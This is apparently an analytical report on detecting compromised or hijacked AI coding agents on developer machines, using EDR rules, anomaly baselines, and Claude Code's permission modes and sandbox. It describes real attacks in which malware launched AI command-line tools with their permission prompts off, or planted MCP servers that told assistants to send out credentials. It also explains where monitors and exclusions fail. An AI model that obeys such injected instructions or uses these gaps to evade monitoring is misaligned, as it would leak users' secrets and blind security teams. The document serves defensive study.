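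**Keeping every alert** avoids this risk but uses up analysts' time. Huntress's *Codex Red* describes a developer who was building two web applications with Codex on a Linux computer in March 2026. When the developer complained that the fans were loud, Codex suggested slowing down the processor. This worked, but the cause was a hidden cryptocurrency miner. Later that day the developer installed Huntress's EDR software, and alerts began to arrive.

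Codex triggered some of the alerts. In one case, it ran a long shell command that suppressed error messages and used `curl` to contact a port on the same machine. Codex was checking whether the developer's application was responding, but an intruder looking for local services might run much the same command. At least two groups of attackers triggered other alerts by installing more miners, copying SSH keys and cloud credentials to an outside server, and trying to shut down the EDR software. Huntress separated Codex's activity from the attackers' by reading Codex's session logs and chat history and comparing the times. It calls this work necessary but time-consuming.

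An exemption for Codex might have helped here, because it would have removed noise while leaving the alerts about the attackers. Huntress thinks the attackers probably got in through a known flaw in one of the web applications. But coding agents often start the applications they are working on. If Codex had started the vulnerable one, the attackers' shells would have descended from Codex, and an exemption would have hidden them too.

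People can create this kind of noise too. Deepwatch's *The Little Defender That Could* describes a June 2026 investigation in which the customer's staff ran PowerShell scripts to search their network for traces of an attack. The scripts contained the strings the investigators were looking for, which created dozens of false leads.

One compromise is to keep the alerts about serious outcomes, and both Elastic and The Hacker News recommend a version of it. Elastic would keep alerts for logins sent through tunnels, the tunnels themselves and startup jobs, and treat child-process alerts as background. The Hacker News would keep alerts for credential access, arguing that running as a trusted user should not give an agent access to everything in the credential store. For noise from retried downloads and oddly written PowerShell, it suggests exceptions based on the agent's process, its working folder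 or the download site's reputation.

The last of these exceptions would have fixed the Codex case, because python.org has an excellent reputation. But the malicious LiteLLM versions were on PyPI, which also has an excellent reputation. A good reputation is reasonable evidence that a website is safe, but much weaker evidence that a particular file on it is safe. A company that adopts these exceptions therefore still needs to check what the downloaded program does when it runs.

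Sorting by outcome is probably the best of the three choices, but it relies on serious harm producing an event that looks serious, as decrypting a password store does. Deleting the only copy of a file called `.env.old` doesn't look serious, and neither does uploading data to a service that the developer uses all day.

### Missed harm: s1ngularity

The s1ngularity attack depended on uploads of that kind. It targeted Nx, a tool for building and testing software projects. Nx is downloaded several million times a week from npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. On 26 August 2025, attackers used a stolen publishing token to release malicious versions of Nx. According to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account, these were available for four hours.

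On an affected computer, the attack worked roughly as follows:

1. The developer installed or updated Nx, and `npm` ran an install script that came with the package.
2. The script collected environment variables (settings that a program receives when it starts, which often include passwords) and access tokens for GitHub and npm.
3. It looked for three AI command-line tools: Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. It started any that it found with their permission prompts off, and told them to search the disk for files likely to hold secrets and to write down the locations.
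4. It created a public repository in the victim's own GitHub account and uploaded what it had found.

GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack* (2025) counted 2,349 different secrets from 1,079 repositories. About half of the secrets were still valid when the company checked. The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make private repositories public. GitGuardian puts the number of these repositories at 10,767, while Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports at least 6,700.

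The AI tools contributed rather little to the damage in the s1ngularity attack. GitGuardian found that the script targeted AI tools on 366 systems, but only 95 of them produced the list of files. Wiz reports that Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests it received. In many other cases the tool searched only Nx's own folder and returned about 15 harmless files. The more than 20,000 files uploaded in Wiz's sample contained fewer than 100 unique valid secrets. Most of the damage came from tokens that the script took directly, without AI. The attack is therefore fairly weak evidence that attackers can use installed agents to steal data effectively, and is more useful as evidence about detection.

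In the published accounts, people and tools away from the endpoint noticed the attack. The Nx team saw that the packages lacked provenance, a signed record of where a package was built, and members of the community also raised the alarm. *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) reports that the security company Socket's package scanner flagged the releases. Wiz contacted more than 50 major affected organisations, and the vast majority said they had seen no sign of the attack before then.

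Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes an attack on one company that began when an employee opened a code editor with an Nx plugin, which triggered an update and ran the malware. Within 72 hours, an attacker had used the stolen GitHub token to become an administrator of the company's cloud systems. The attacker copied files, shut down production servers and published the company's internal code. The company detected the activity three days after the first infection, and the report mentions no alert from the laptop. Kaspersky sells endpoint protection, but the advice in its *Serious NX build compromise* for finding infections is to check package versions and GitHub logs.

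None of these accounts mentions an EDR product blocking or reporting the attack while it was under way. This suggests that endpoint detection did badly, but doesn't prove it. Nobody has published how many of the affected computers ran EDR, or whether silent rules marked some of the events. The samples are also biased because researchers found victims through the leaked data, so they would not include a laptop where an EDR product had stopped the script.

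Little of the attack may have stood out, partly because its steps resemble normal activity or may leave no record. `npm` runs install scripts all the time, and developers' computers send data to GitHub all day. A process can read its own environment variables without producing an event, and many sensors don't record ordinary file reads. About 85 percent of the infected systems were Macs, according to GitGuardian, and Kaspersky notes that the script stopped immediately on Windows, so Windows telemetry like Sophos's would have contained almost nothing of the attack.

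The one distinctive event, however, was an install script starting an AI agent with its permission prompts off and the attackers' request on the command line. A detection rule for this is easy to write once someone has thought to look for it. After the attack, Nichols's *NX Breach* advised companies to search for those command-line options and for unusual child processes of AI tools, such as `whoami`, which prints the current user's name. It also suggested using Sysmon or EDR data to spot AI tools collecting files, although Sysmon would help only with files the tools write.

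### When the attack is already known

Endpoint products detect an attack better once somebody has described it. In the June 2026 case from Deepwatch, a later npm attack called Mini Shai-Hulud had put a malicious file, `setup.js`, into a company's code repositories. Microsoft had written about the malware in May. Whenever a developer downloaded the file, Defender recognised and quarantined it, sometimes after a delay. Deepwatch found no evidence that the file ever ran, although the company had dozens of computers with AI coding tools whose settings the malware could have exploited.

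Quarantining a known file is easy, but attackers can change the file quickly. CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026) reports an attempt to write rules for an attack's behaviour instead. SANDWORM_MODE was a worm that spread through 19 npm packages and became public in February 2026. Among other things, it installed its own MCP server and added it to the settings of Claude Desktop, Cursor and other AI tools. The server then instructed the AI assistant to read SSH keys and cloud credentials and pass them on through a tool call.

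CrowdStrike's engineers knew what the worm did, so they could design rules specifically for it. They investigated 14 of its behaviours. Nine produced a usable signal, and only two were distinctive enough for alerts that customers would see. The successful rules combined process ancestry with a narrow target by flagging a Node.js process that acted on a file or command with few legitimate uses. The engineers gave up on behaviours that produced the same telemetry as normal development. The worm published packages and pushed code as release software does thousands of times a day, and its file deletion looked like a routine clean-up.

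This is the strongest support for the claim that an attack's effects also occur in ordinary work, since these engineers had every other advantage but the events themselves didn't differ. The worm performs many of these actions on the same machine, and one good alert may be enough to expose it, so this result doesn't mean that EDR would miss 12 out of 14 infections. The alert also has to come early enough. On developers' computers the worm waits between 48 and 96 hours before it unpacks its main program, and CrowdStrike warns that by then some companies may no longer have the record of the package being installed.

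## Behaviour that departs from the usual pattern

A rule for a known attack works only after somebody has described the attack. Anomaly detection compares activity with a baseline, a record of what usually happens, so it could in principle catch a new worm on its first day. One premise of the argument against conventional EDR is that agents have no stable baseline. If that is true, anomaly detection can't work on them.

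### Profiles of users

The idea of detecting intruders by their unusual behaviour is older than EDR. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, traces it to a 1980 report by James P. Anderson about masqueraders, intruders who use somebody else's account. A masquerader's activity adds to the owner's, so Anderson expected to see use at odd hours, unusually frequent use, unusual volumes of data, or access to programs and files that the owner rarely touches.

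Dorothy Denning's paper "An Intrusion-Detection Model" (1987) turned this into a general design. The computer writes a record of each action, including who did it, to what and when. From these records the system builds profiles, each of which summarises one measure of behaviour, such as the number of files a user opens in an hour. One of Denning's tests flags a new value if it lies outside

mean ± *d* × standard deviation

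A test that flags values at least *d* standard deviations from the mean can flag no more than 1/*d*² of them, whatever their distribution. With *d* = 4, it flags at most 6.25 percent of the values, and usually far fewer.

A hypothetical developer opens 200 files an hour on average, with a standard deviation of 50. With *d* = 4, the test flags any hour with more than 400 files. The developer then installs a coding agent, which searches whole projects under the same account, and the test raises alarms all day. After a few weeks, the profile might have a mean of 2,000 and a standard deviation of 1,500, which puts the limit at 8,000. The alarms stop, but the higher limit also applies to files opened without the agent, so a thief who logs in with the developer's password can now copy several thousand files an hour without triggering an alarm.

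### Sequences of system calls

In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues built a baseline of normal behaviour for programs instead of people. They recorded the order of system calls made by programs that run with administrator rights, ignoring the calls' arguments and timing.

The worked example starts with a normal run of eight system calls: `open`, `read`, `mmap`, `mmap`, `open`, `getrlimit`, `mmap`, `close`. For each call, the method records which calls come one, two and three places later.

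| Call | One place later | Two places later | Three places later |
|---|---|---|---|
| `open` | `read`, `getrlimit` | `mmap` | `mmap`, `close` |
| `read` | `mmap` | `mmap` | `open` |
| `mmap` | `mmap`, `open`, `close` | `open`, `getrlimit` | `getrlimit`, `mmap` |
| `getrlimit` | `mmap` | `close` | |

Now suppose a new run has `open` in fourth place, where the normal run had `mmap`. Four pairs in it are missing from the table:

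- `open` three places after the first `open`
- `open` two places after `read`
- `open` directly after the new `open`
- `getrlimit` two places after the new `open`

A run of *L* calls with a lookahead of *k* contains *k*(*L* − (*k* + 1)/2) pairs, which is 18 here. The mismatch rate is therefore 4 out of 18, or 22 percent.

In the main test, Forrest and colleagues sent 112 varied messages through `sendmail`, a program that delivers email. This produced more than 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 distinct entries in the table. Other common programs had mismatch rates of roughly 5 to 32 percent against this baseline. Successful attacks on `sendmail` had rates between 0.3 and 4.2 percent, with a window of six calls. A harmless fault, in which two mailboxes kept forwarding a message to each other, had a rate of 1.8 percent, higher than one of the successful attacks. The method could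 therefore be used to detect unusual behaviour, but not to determine from the score whether it was an attack.

Forrest and colleagues gave two reasons why the method should work. Most programs' code doesn't change, so they make system calls in a consistent order, and an attack that exploits a flaw in a program is likely to disturb that order. The first reason probably holds for a coding agent, because the agent program's code is fixed between updates and its loop of reading a reply, starting a shell and sending back the output should produce much the same calls on every task.

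The second reason doesn't hold for prompt injection, because an injected instruction doesn't exploit a flaw in the agent program's code. It changes the text the model reads, which then changes the arguments of the commands the agent runs. This method ignores those arguments. Forrest and colleagues also expected a successful intruder to start a new process, which would stand out in `sendmail`, but a coding agent starts new processes constantly. An agent can therefore have a stable baseline of system calls that doesn't help detect a hijacking. For a similar reason, Forrest and colleagues expected their method to miss an intruder who used another person's account.

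### What might stay the same

A detector that includes the command-line arguments has the opposite problem, because agents write new commands for each task, and Yagubyan's models varied their arguments even when repeating a task. A useful baseline therefore needs features that depend on the arguments but vary less than the full command line.

| Feature | Why it might be stable | What would change it |
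|---|---|---|
| Destinations contacted | The agent's own process mainly contacts its model provider and a few related services | Web searches, new MCP servers, and commands such as `curl` |
| Files that hold secrets | There are few such files, and few programs normally read each one | A new project or cloud account |
| Background jobs | Most coding tasks don't need one | A user who wants a scheduled report or a permanent local server |
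| Working hours | People keep fairly regular hours | Agents that work overnight |

Only the remote service contacted distinguished real agents from the look-alike scripts of Canale and Soulis, so destinations provide information that other features lack. In *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to find traces of AI agents outside human control, a machine learning engineer suggested that agents may consistently favour particular domain names and cloud providers. Another recommendation from the study's interviews was to treat agents like human intruders, because trying to tell them apart would be futile. These are expert opinions about traces across the internet, so they are only a source of ideas for endpoint logs.

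Network destinations are much more useful for detecting unusual behaviour in the agent's own process than in its descendant processes. A company could list the services that Claude Code itself contacts in a week, but the commands it runs may contact any site a developer might need, and a web search can lead the agent to a site that nobody in the company has visited before.

Which secret-holding files an agent reads is probably the best feature in principle. An agent that reads its own access token every morning is behaving as usual, but its first read of the browser's password database is worth investigating. The data is hard to get. Elastic's detection rule *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* is meant to detect this behaviour, but on Linux it receives events only when a tool creates a file, not when the tool reads one.

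Background jobs are rarer and easier to record. In Elastic's tunnelling case, a detector with a baseline showing how rarely agents install startup items could have flagged the LaunchAgents without any information about the tunnelling domain.

Working hours were among Anderson's original signs of a masquerader, but they are now a poor one. An interviewee in *Signals in the Noise* pointed out that agents running around the clock don't follow human schedules. Night-time activity may therefore help an analyst find an agent, but it doesn't show whether the agent has been hijacked, because ordinary agents can also be active then. If agents share the user's account, night-time activity also stops being a sign that someone has stolen the password.

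The premise that agents have no stable baseline therefore does not hold for some of these features. However, a detector that relies on those features misses any harmful action that does not change them, such as deleting the wrong file in the project folder.

### Tests on real agent runs

An agent with a narrow job is the easiest to model. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes a detector that learns the order of an agent's steps, and which steps depend on others, from the logs of the gateway that carries its tool calls. Its developers tried it at a technology company while staff attacked the company's own agent as an internal exercise. The agent had a fixed workflow of five stages, from collecting context to writing a report. Of 1,087 tool responses, 14 contained instructions meant to change the agent's behaviour, including one to call an extra tool for a "security check". An extra call stands out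 in a workflow like this, but a general coding agent has no fixed order of steps, so the trial doesn't show much about how well the detector would work on laptops.

Profiles of tool calls can also miss what happens inside a call. In an example from *AgentSpy* (2026), a set of instructions for the agent includes a step that runs a script called `sync_cache.sh`. The script sends private keys to an outsider before doing the expected work. The agent's record contains one successful shell call, and only the system-level log shows the keys being sent. A baseline of tool names would not flag another shell call.

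Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, provides more useful numbers. The study covers 2,823 agent runs and trains its monitors only on healthy ones. The monitors use the agent's own records, including the text of each step, the tools it called, errors and timing. The main monitor predicts the next step from the earlier ones and measures how far the prediction was off. It then adds up the surprises:

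*S*<sub>t</sub> = max(0, *S*<sub>t−1</sub> + *z*<sub>t</sub> − *κ*)

Here *z*<sub>t</sub> is the surprise at step *t*, measured relative to healthy runs, and *κ* is a small allowance for ordinary variation. The monitor raises an alarm when *S* passes a threshold that few healthy runs reach. For example, with *κ* = 0.5 and a threshold of 2.5, three consecutive surprises of 1.5 raise *S* to 1, 2 and then 3. The third step triggers an alarm, although none of the surprises was large enough to trigger one alone.

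To test what happens when the model changes, Dubey trained a monitor on an agent that used one small open model, Qwen2.5, and applied it to an agent that used another, Llama 3.1. The tasks and tools were the same. The monitor flagged 75 percent of the healthy runs. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, was 0.527; guessing would give 0.5. After Dubey recalibrated the monitor on healthy runs of the new model, the AUROC rose to 0.885.

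This partly supports the premise about baselines. A detailed baseline can become useless as soon as the model changes, but the new model also has regularities that a monitor can learn. Switching to another company's model is presumably a bigger change than an ordinary update, so most updates should cause a smaller loss. Refitting the monitor takes under two seconds. Collecting new runs that are known to be healthy is harder, particularly on a real laptop, where the training data might already include an attack.

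In one comparison, a calibrated monitor caught 54 percent of failures and wrongly flagged 11 of 63 healthy runs, or 17 percent. With so few healthy runs, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 29 percent. A set of fixed checks, which recalculated the agent's stated total from the tool results it had received, caught 60 percent of the same failures with no false alarms. These failures were errors such as wrong totals and skipped tool calls, and most failures elsewhere in the study were faults the researcher injected, so neither result is a detection rate for attacks.

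Results on two outside collections of agent runs are closer to the security problem. In one, 61 percent of failures ended within three steps of the first mistake, so the monitor had little time to gather evidence. It detected only 4.8 percent of failures at a threshold meant to flag 5 percent of healthy runs. A theft caused by injected instructions could be just as short, with one file read and one web request. In the other collection, the monitor caught about half of the runs in which an agent took actions with excessive privileges, but only 4 percent of those in which it gave inaccurate information. This is mildly encouraging for endpoint monitoring, since system events record actions better than statements. But an EDR product wouldn't have the tool results that Dubey's monitors relied on, and the models in the study were small or fairly old.

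### Whose baseline?

A company can build a baseline for each machine, user or agent product, or for its whole fleet of computers. A narrower baseline fits its subject better but is based on less historical data.

A developer who starts a new project may need new packages, a new test server and new credentials in one morning, and a detector that uses a baseline for a single machine would flag all of them. A baseline for each user covers both the person's laptop and desktop, but mixes the person's behaviour with the agent's. Giving the agent its own account would separate the two, if the agent supports this.

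A baseline for an agent product, such as Claude Code across all the company's Macs, draws on much more data and doesn't depend on one person's habits, but updates to the agent can make it inaccurate. Forrest and colleagues made each baseline specific to a software version and its configuration, and a company could start a new one for each version of the agent. A detector could also compare machines with each other. If 500 laptops contact a new address within an hour of receiving the same update, the update is the likely explanation, and one alert is enough.

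However, a malicious update can also change behaviour on many computers at once. The compromised versions of Nx and LiteLLM could have reached many computers in a company on the same day, so a detector that dismissed changes shared by many machines would dismiss such an attack. A better design would merge the 500 alerts into one but still send it to an analyst to check.

A fleet baseline treats something as usual if it is common anywhere in the company. It is good at finding rare things, such as a tunnelling program on one laptop out of 5,000, but tends to miss ordinary things in the wrong place, such as the finance team's agent starting to use a database tool that the engineers' agents use every day. It is probably most sensible to use a product baseline for destinations and background jobs, and a narrower one for secrets, where the list of files is short enough that individual histories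 don't need much data.

DQ Channels reports that CrowdStrike has announced Agent Insider Threat Detection, which learns the normal behaviour of both an agent and its owner and flags departures even when they break no policy. Separate profiles for the agent and owner would be better than a shared one, provided the product can distinguish the agent's actions from the owner's. DQ Channels gives no detection or false positive rates, so it is too early to say how well the product works.

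### Rules for values not seen before

The simplest baseline is a list of values that have already occurred. Elastic's "new terms" rules take this approach. Each rule searches recent events for values in a chosen field, such as a website's name, and raises an alert if a value didn't appear during an earlier period called the history window. Elastic's *New terms rules* warns that a short window causes too many false positives, because many values then look new.

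Elastic's *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* (2025) applies this to AI tools on Macs. It works as follows:

1. The rule selects connection attempts by processes with names such as `claude`, `codex`, `cursor` or `npx`.
2. It discards connections to a list of familiar domains.
3. It raises an alert if none of the selected processes has contacted the domain in the past seven days.

The rule checks only the domain, so all Macs that report to the same system share one baseline. Once an AI tool on one Mac has contacted a site, the site is no longer new for the others. But a service that an agent uses once a month will look new every time. According to the Elastic documentation, a new terms rule can combine up to three fields, so a company could look for new pairs of computer and domain instead. This would catch an agent on a second laptop contacting the same malicious site, but it would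 also produce more alerts.

Ordinary behaviour varies widely, so the rule needs a long list of familiar domains to exclude. Elastic excluded 69 domain patterns in December 2025 and 106 by September 2026. The additions include Stripe, Asana, a site that serves images of national flags, and the MCP servers of Notion, Slack and Linear. Elastic still expects false alarms when vendors change their infrastructure or developers try new MCP servers.

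Attackers can also use many of the excluded services, which include GitHub, Amazon's cloud and Cloudflare's file storage, because anyone can open an account there. A hijacked agent that uploaded stolen files to a public GitHub repository, as the s1ngularity script did, would not trigger the rule. The rule also misses connections made by `curl` or Python, even when an agent started them, because neither is on its list of process names.

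Elastic's *Unusual Process Modifying GenAI Configuration File* (2025) is a rule that monitors the configuration folders of tools such as Claude, Cursor and Codex. It raises an alert when a program changes a configuration file for the first time in seven days. An attacker who can edit an agent's configuration can add a malicious MCP server, which the agent will start the next time it runs.

This rule should work well against unfamiliar malware. It is weaker against prompt injection, which its description also mentions, because the agent itself then edits the file. If the agent has changed a watched file in the past week, the rule treats it as familiar. The same applies to `node`, the kind of process that CrowdStrike's rules for the SANDWORM_MODE worm looked for. On a fleet where Gemini CLI regularly updates its settings under `node`, a malicious script that also runs under `node` may look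 familiar too.

In the early version of this rule, Elastic excluded only lock files and a handful of GitHub Copilot files. The current version excludes dozens of file types and folders, including Claude's plugin folder. The rule is supposed to cover MCP-related files in VS Code's extensions folder, but Elastic later excluded the entire folder, so that part of the rule can never match.

In March 2026, Elastic adjusted these two rules and two others. The change note accompanying its *Execution via OpenClaw Agent* (2026) records how much noise each adjustment removed.

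| Rule | What triggers it | Noise removed | What Elastic excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual domain | A domain not seen before | 34% | More familiar domains |
| Configuration files | A program not seen before | 19% | More file paths |
| Sensitive files | An AI tool opening a listed file | 74% | A "Local State" file |
| OpenClaw | The agent starting a shell or similar program | 99% | Four command lines that list nearby network devices |

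The two rules with fixed conditions improved far more than the two based on new values. In the OpenClaw case, almost all the noise came from one routine check that the agent ran repeatedly. The largest source of noise in the sensitive-files rule was similar, and the published version of that rule now ignores Claude reading its own "Local State" file on Windows. A new terms rule already suppresses repeats, so its remaining noise comes from many different harmless values that are each rare. Removing that noise takes many exclusions, and each one gives an attacker another way to avoid detection.

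This explanation rests on one round of changes to four rules. The note gives no alert counts, so readers can't calculate how many remain after a 34 percent cut. It also doesn't report whether Elastic tested the narrower rules against attacks. Elastic still rates the noise from both new terms rules as "medium".

### The base-rate problem

Suppose a company's agents run 10,000 sessions a day, about as many as Uber's monitoring system handled, and one of them is hostile. A detector with 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate would flag an average of 0.9 hostile sessions and about 100 harmless ones each day, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be real.

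In general, if *π* is the share of sessions that are hostile, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = *rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.9 | 8% |
| 0.009% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% |

For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 harmless session in 11,000. Better recall would barely help, since there is only one hostile session a day to find. Even that is a high estimate for most companies. With one hostile session a month, the detector with a 1 percent false positive rate would raise about 3,000 false alarms a month and an average of 0.9 real ones.

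Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 1999. He imagined a small installation with a million audit records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even with perfect recall, a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would make a third of alarms false. At 100 false alarms a day, only about 2 percent of alarms would be real, and Axelsson thought staff would soon learn to ignore them all. The "base-rate fallacy" is the common mistake of judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while forgetting how rare the event is.

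Monitors might have to improve considerably on the result in Dubey's comparison. In the hypothetical company, a detector that flagged 17 percent of harmless sessions and caught 54 percent of hostile ones would raise about 1,700 false alarms a day, and roughly 1 alarm in 3,200 would be real. This is only a rough guide, because the study measured failures rather than attacks.

It also matters whether a detector judges single events or whole sessions, because one that looks reliable on single events can still raise far too many false alarms over a session. In the Sysdig session, an agent started 64 programs in ten seconds. If a detector judged each program start separately, and its errors were independent, it would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 700,000 per start to reach 1 in 11,000 for the whole session. Longer sessions would require an even lower rate per start. Real errors tend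 to cluster, which makes the requirement less strict.

Axelsson's calculation also applies to rules for known attacks, and he doubted that even these could achieve such low false positive rates. Their advantage is that an engineer can base them on behaviour that is very rare in legitimate work. An anomaly detector flags anything unusual, and most unusual activity on a developer's computer is harmless.

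Requiring two unusual features before raising an alarm can improve precision. If a second test had the same recall and false positive rate as the first, and its errors were independent, the hypothetical company would get about 1 false alarm and 0.8 real ones a day, so nearly half the alarms would be real. But the errors usually aren't independent. When a developer starts a project with a new client, the agent may contact a new domain, read a new credential and install a new background service within the same hour, all at the developer's request.

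## Behaviour that exceeds what was permitted

An anomaly detector flags a new client's project because everything in it is new. A written specification of what the agent may do could allow all of it in advance, including actions that no machine in the company has performed before. A general-purpose agent has no such specification for its behaviour as a whole, which is the argument against conventional EDR, but developers and companies already set limits on parts of that behaviour, and a monitor can use those limits.

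### Programs with one job

*Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs* (Ko, 1995) describes a way to monitor programs that run with administrator rights. These programs had many flaws that were hard to find, so Ko instead specified each program's desirable behaviour, based on its function and the system's security policy. A monitor compared the program's audit records with this specification and reported every departure. The prototype detected several known attacks immediately. Ko, Ruschitzka and Levitt published a fuller version of the method in 1997.

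In its simplest form, if *P* is the set of actions that the specification permits and *T* is the set of actions the program took, the violations are

*V* = *T* ∖ *P*

or everything in *T* that is not in *P*. A specification for a mail server might let it listen on the mail port, read its own settings, and write to users' mailboxes and a log. If an attacker exploits a flaw and makes the server start a shell, the shell is in *V*, even if nobody knew about the flaw. A first message to a new employee causes no alarm, because the specification covers every mailbox.

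This works because a mail server has the same job every day, so *P* can be small and still complete. A coding agent might repair a test in the morning and set up a database in the afternoon, and either job may need almost any command that developers use. If *P* contains all those commands, *V* stays empty even when a hijacked agent reads an SSH key with `cat` and sends it away with `curl`, but a small *P* fills *V* with legitimate work. A new specification for each task would not help much, since the agent often discovers what it needs along the way, as it did with the missing browser in the `npm test` example.

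The practical alternative is a partial specification, which sets limits on a few things and leaves the rest open. Permission prompts, lists of allowed commands, sandboxes and lists of approved MCP servers all work this way.

### Permission modes in Claude Code

Claude Code is a useful example because Anthropic documents its limits in detail. Its permission mode determines which actions it can take without the user's approval.

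| Mode | Runs without asking | Other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading project files, read-only commands | Claude Code asks the user |
| Accept edits | The same, plus edits and commands such as `rm` and `mv` in the working folder | Claude Code asks the user |
| Plan | Reading and exploring | Edits usually wait until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Reading, and most edits in the working folder | A second model, the classifier, allows or blocks nearly all of them |
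| Don't ask | What Manual mode allows, plus actions on the user's allow-list | Claude Code denies them |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | A few exceptions, such as deleting the home folder |

Users and administrators can add deny rules, which apply in every mode. These rules match commands as the agent writes them, so a rule against `git push` would probably not stop a script that runs `git push` internally.

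Whether an accident such as the deletion of `.env.old` happens depends largely on the mode. In Manual mode, Claude Code would ask before running `rm`. In accept-edits mode, it would delete the file without asking, because the file is in the working folder. In auto mode, the classifier should block the deletion, since by default it blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. However, the same documentation also lists ordinary file operations in the working folder as allowed, so the outcome depends on how the classifier categorises the command. In bypass mode, Claude Code would delete the file without asking.

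The classifier's list covers several other cases that endpoint rules handle badly, including production deployments, force pushes (which overwrite a shared project's history), tunnels like the one on Elastic's Mac, and starting another agent with its permission checks off. The list would give a company that had never written a policy on tunnels a default one.

Auto mode has been the default for terminal and VS Code sessions since version 2.1.283, so on many laptops a model now determines what the agent may do. A model can cover far more situations than fixed rules, but the standard it applies is less exact. Ko's monitor would always return the same result for the same record, while a classifier may not. The user can also tell the agent in conversation not to push code, and the classifier will treat this as a limit, but the limit can be lost if Claude Code drops the message when it shortens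 a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a guarantee.

### The sandbox

Permission modes determine whether a command starts. Claude Code's sandbox restricts what the command can reach once it is running, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The operating system enforces the restriction, so it applies to every program the command starts, including install scripts that the model never read.

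According to Anthropic, a sandboxed command can by default write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. It has no direct network access. A proxy outside the sandbox checks each site's name against a list that starts empty, and any site not on it needs approval.

The limits on reading are much looser. A sandboxed command can read nearly the whole computer, including SSH keys and cloud credentials, unless someone lists those files as forbidden. The sandbox has no built-in list of credentials to protect.

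The sandbox also has large gaps in coverage. It is off by default and does not work on native Windows. It applies only to shell commands, so the agent's built-in file tools, local MCP servers and hooks all run outside it. If a company blocks sandboxed commands from reading `~/.ssh`, the agent's Read tool can still open keys stored there unless a separate permission rule stops it. If a component the sandbox requires is missing, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed by default, though administrators can make it refuse to start instead.

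### Where a denial leaves a record

When a permission check stops a command, no process starts, so an endpoint sensor has nothing to record. When the sandbox stops a command partway, the sensor can record the process but may well miss the refused action. Most evidence of denials is therefore in the agent program.

| What stops the action | Record on the agent's side | Likely endpoint record |
|---|---|---|
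| The user or a permission rule | A `tool_decision` event, if the company exports these | None |
| The auto-mode classifier | A notification and an entry under "Recently blocked" | None |
| The classifier failing to give a verdict | An error message, with no "Recently blocked" entry | None |
| The sandbox, for a file write | An error such as "Operation not permitted" in the command's output | The command's process |
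| The sandbox proxy, for a website | The name of the refused site in the command's result | The command's process, and perhaps its connection to the proxy |

A security team can collect some of this centrally. Claude Code can export its events through OpenTelemetry, a common format for sending logs and measurements between systems. The export is off by default, but administrators can turn it on for everyone and stop developers from redirecting it. Optional trace records also include how long each tool call waited for a permission decision. Elastic offers a ready-made integration that imports `tool_decision` events into its security product.

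The version of this event that Anthropic documents for Claude Cowork records the tool's name, whether the call was accepted or rejected, and the source of that decision. The source can be the configuration, a hook or the user, with separate values for one-time and permanent approval. This lets an analyst tell whether a company rule or the developer blocked an action. However, the tool's name may identify only the shell, in which case the analyst still needs to find out which command Claude Code rejected.

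According to the documentation, sandbox errors go to the model as part of the command's result. A company that wants its own log of blocked network requests can replace the built-in proxy with one that records them. But Claude Code's list of allowed sites then no longer applies, so the company's proxy must also filter the traffic.

The sandbox can also produce misleading endpoint events. On Linux, it creates empty read-only files at some of the paths where Claude Code keeps its settings, to stop commands from creating real settings files there. It normally removes them afterwards, but they stay behind if something kills the session. An analyst watching those folders for tampering might easily mistake them for signs of an attack.

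### Denials as a signal

A denied call is an attractive signal because it means the agent tried to cross a limit that somebody had set. The attempt also failed, so the analyst has time to investigate. A monitor that has the `tool_decision` events could raise an alert whenever the configuration rejects a call.

Most such alerts would be false alarms, because agents run into limits during ordinary work. In the Codex case from Sophos, the agent was trying to install Python and kept triggering endpoint rules. Agents also run into sandbox limits. In Claude Code's sandbox, Docker doesn't work, most database programs can't connect, and on a Mac, `git` can't reach a server over SSH. An agent that tries any of these will get an error that looks much like a blocked attack.

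Some refusals are part of the design, so a denial followed by success through another route is normal. In auto mode with the sandbox on, the agent lists the sites that a command will need. If it omits one, the proxy refuses the connection and names the site, and the agent runs the command again with that site added. The agent may also retry a failed command outside the sandbox. In Manual mode the user has to approve this retry, but an existing rule that allows `curl` also allows it to run outside the sandbox.

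Counting denials is therefore a poor detection method. Anthropic's auto mode uses a count to decide when to pause and ask the user, which it does after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. This is a sensible point to involve a person, but Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the company's systems.

Detection works much better when it considers which limit the agent hit. The hypothetical company has 10,000 sessions a day, one of them hostile. If 30 percent of harmless sessions run into some limit, an alert on every such session produces about 3,000 false alarms a day. Suppose instead that the company alerts only when an agent tries to open the SSH folder, which it forbids. If agents try this in 1 in 5,000 harmless sessions and in half of hostile ones, the alert would produce about two false alarms a day and one real alarm every two days, for a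 precision of 20 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show why a few narrow limits on things agents rarely need are more useful for detection than a long list of general restrictions.

### Checking an MCP tool against its description

Companies can also keep a list of approved MCP servers and treat any other server as a violation. An endpoint sensor can help enforce this for local servers, because their launch commands appear in the log. However, the list doesn't control what an approved server does once it starts. If the launch command fetches a package by name without specifying a version, an approved server can run code that nobody has reviewed.

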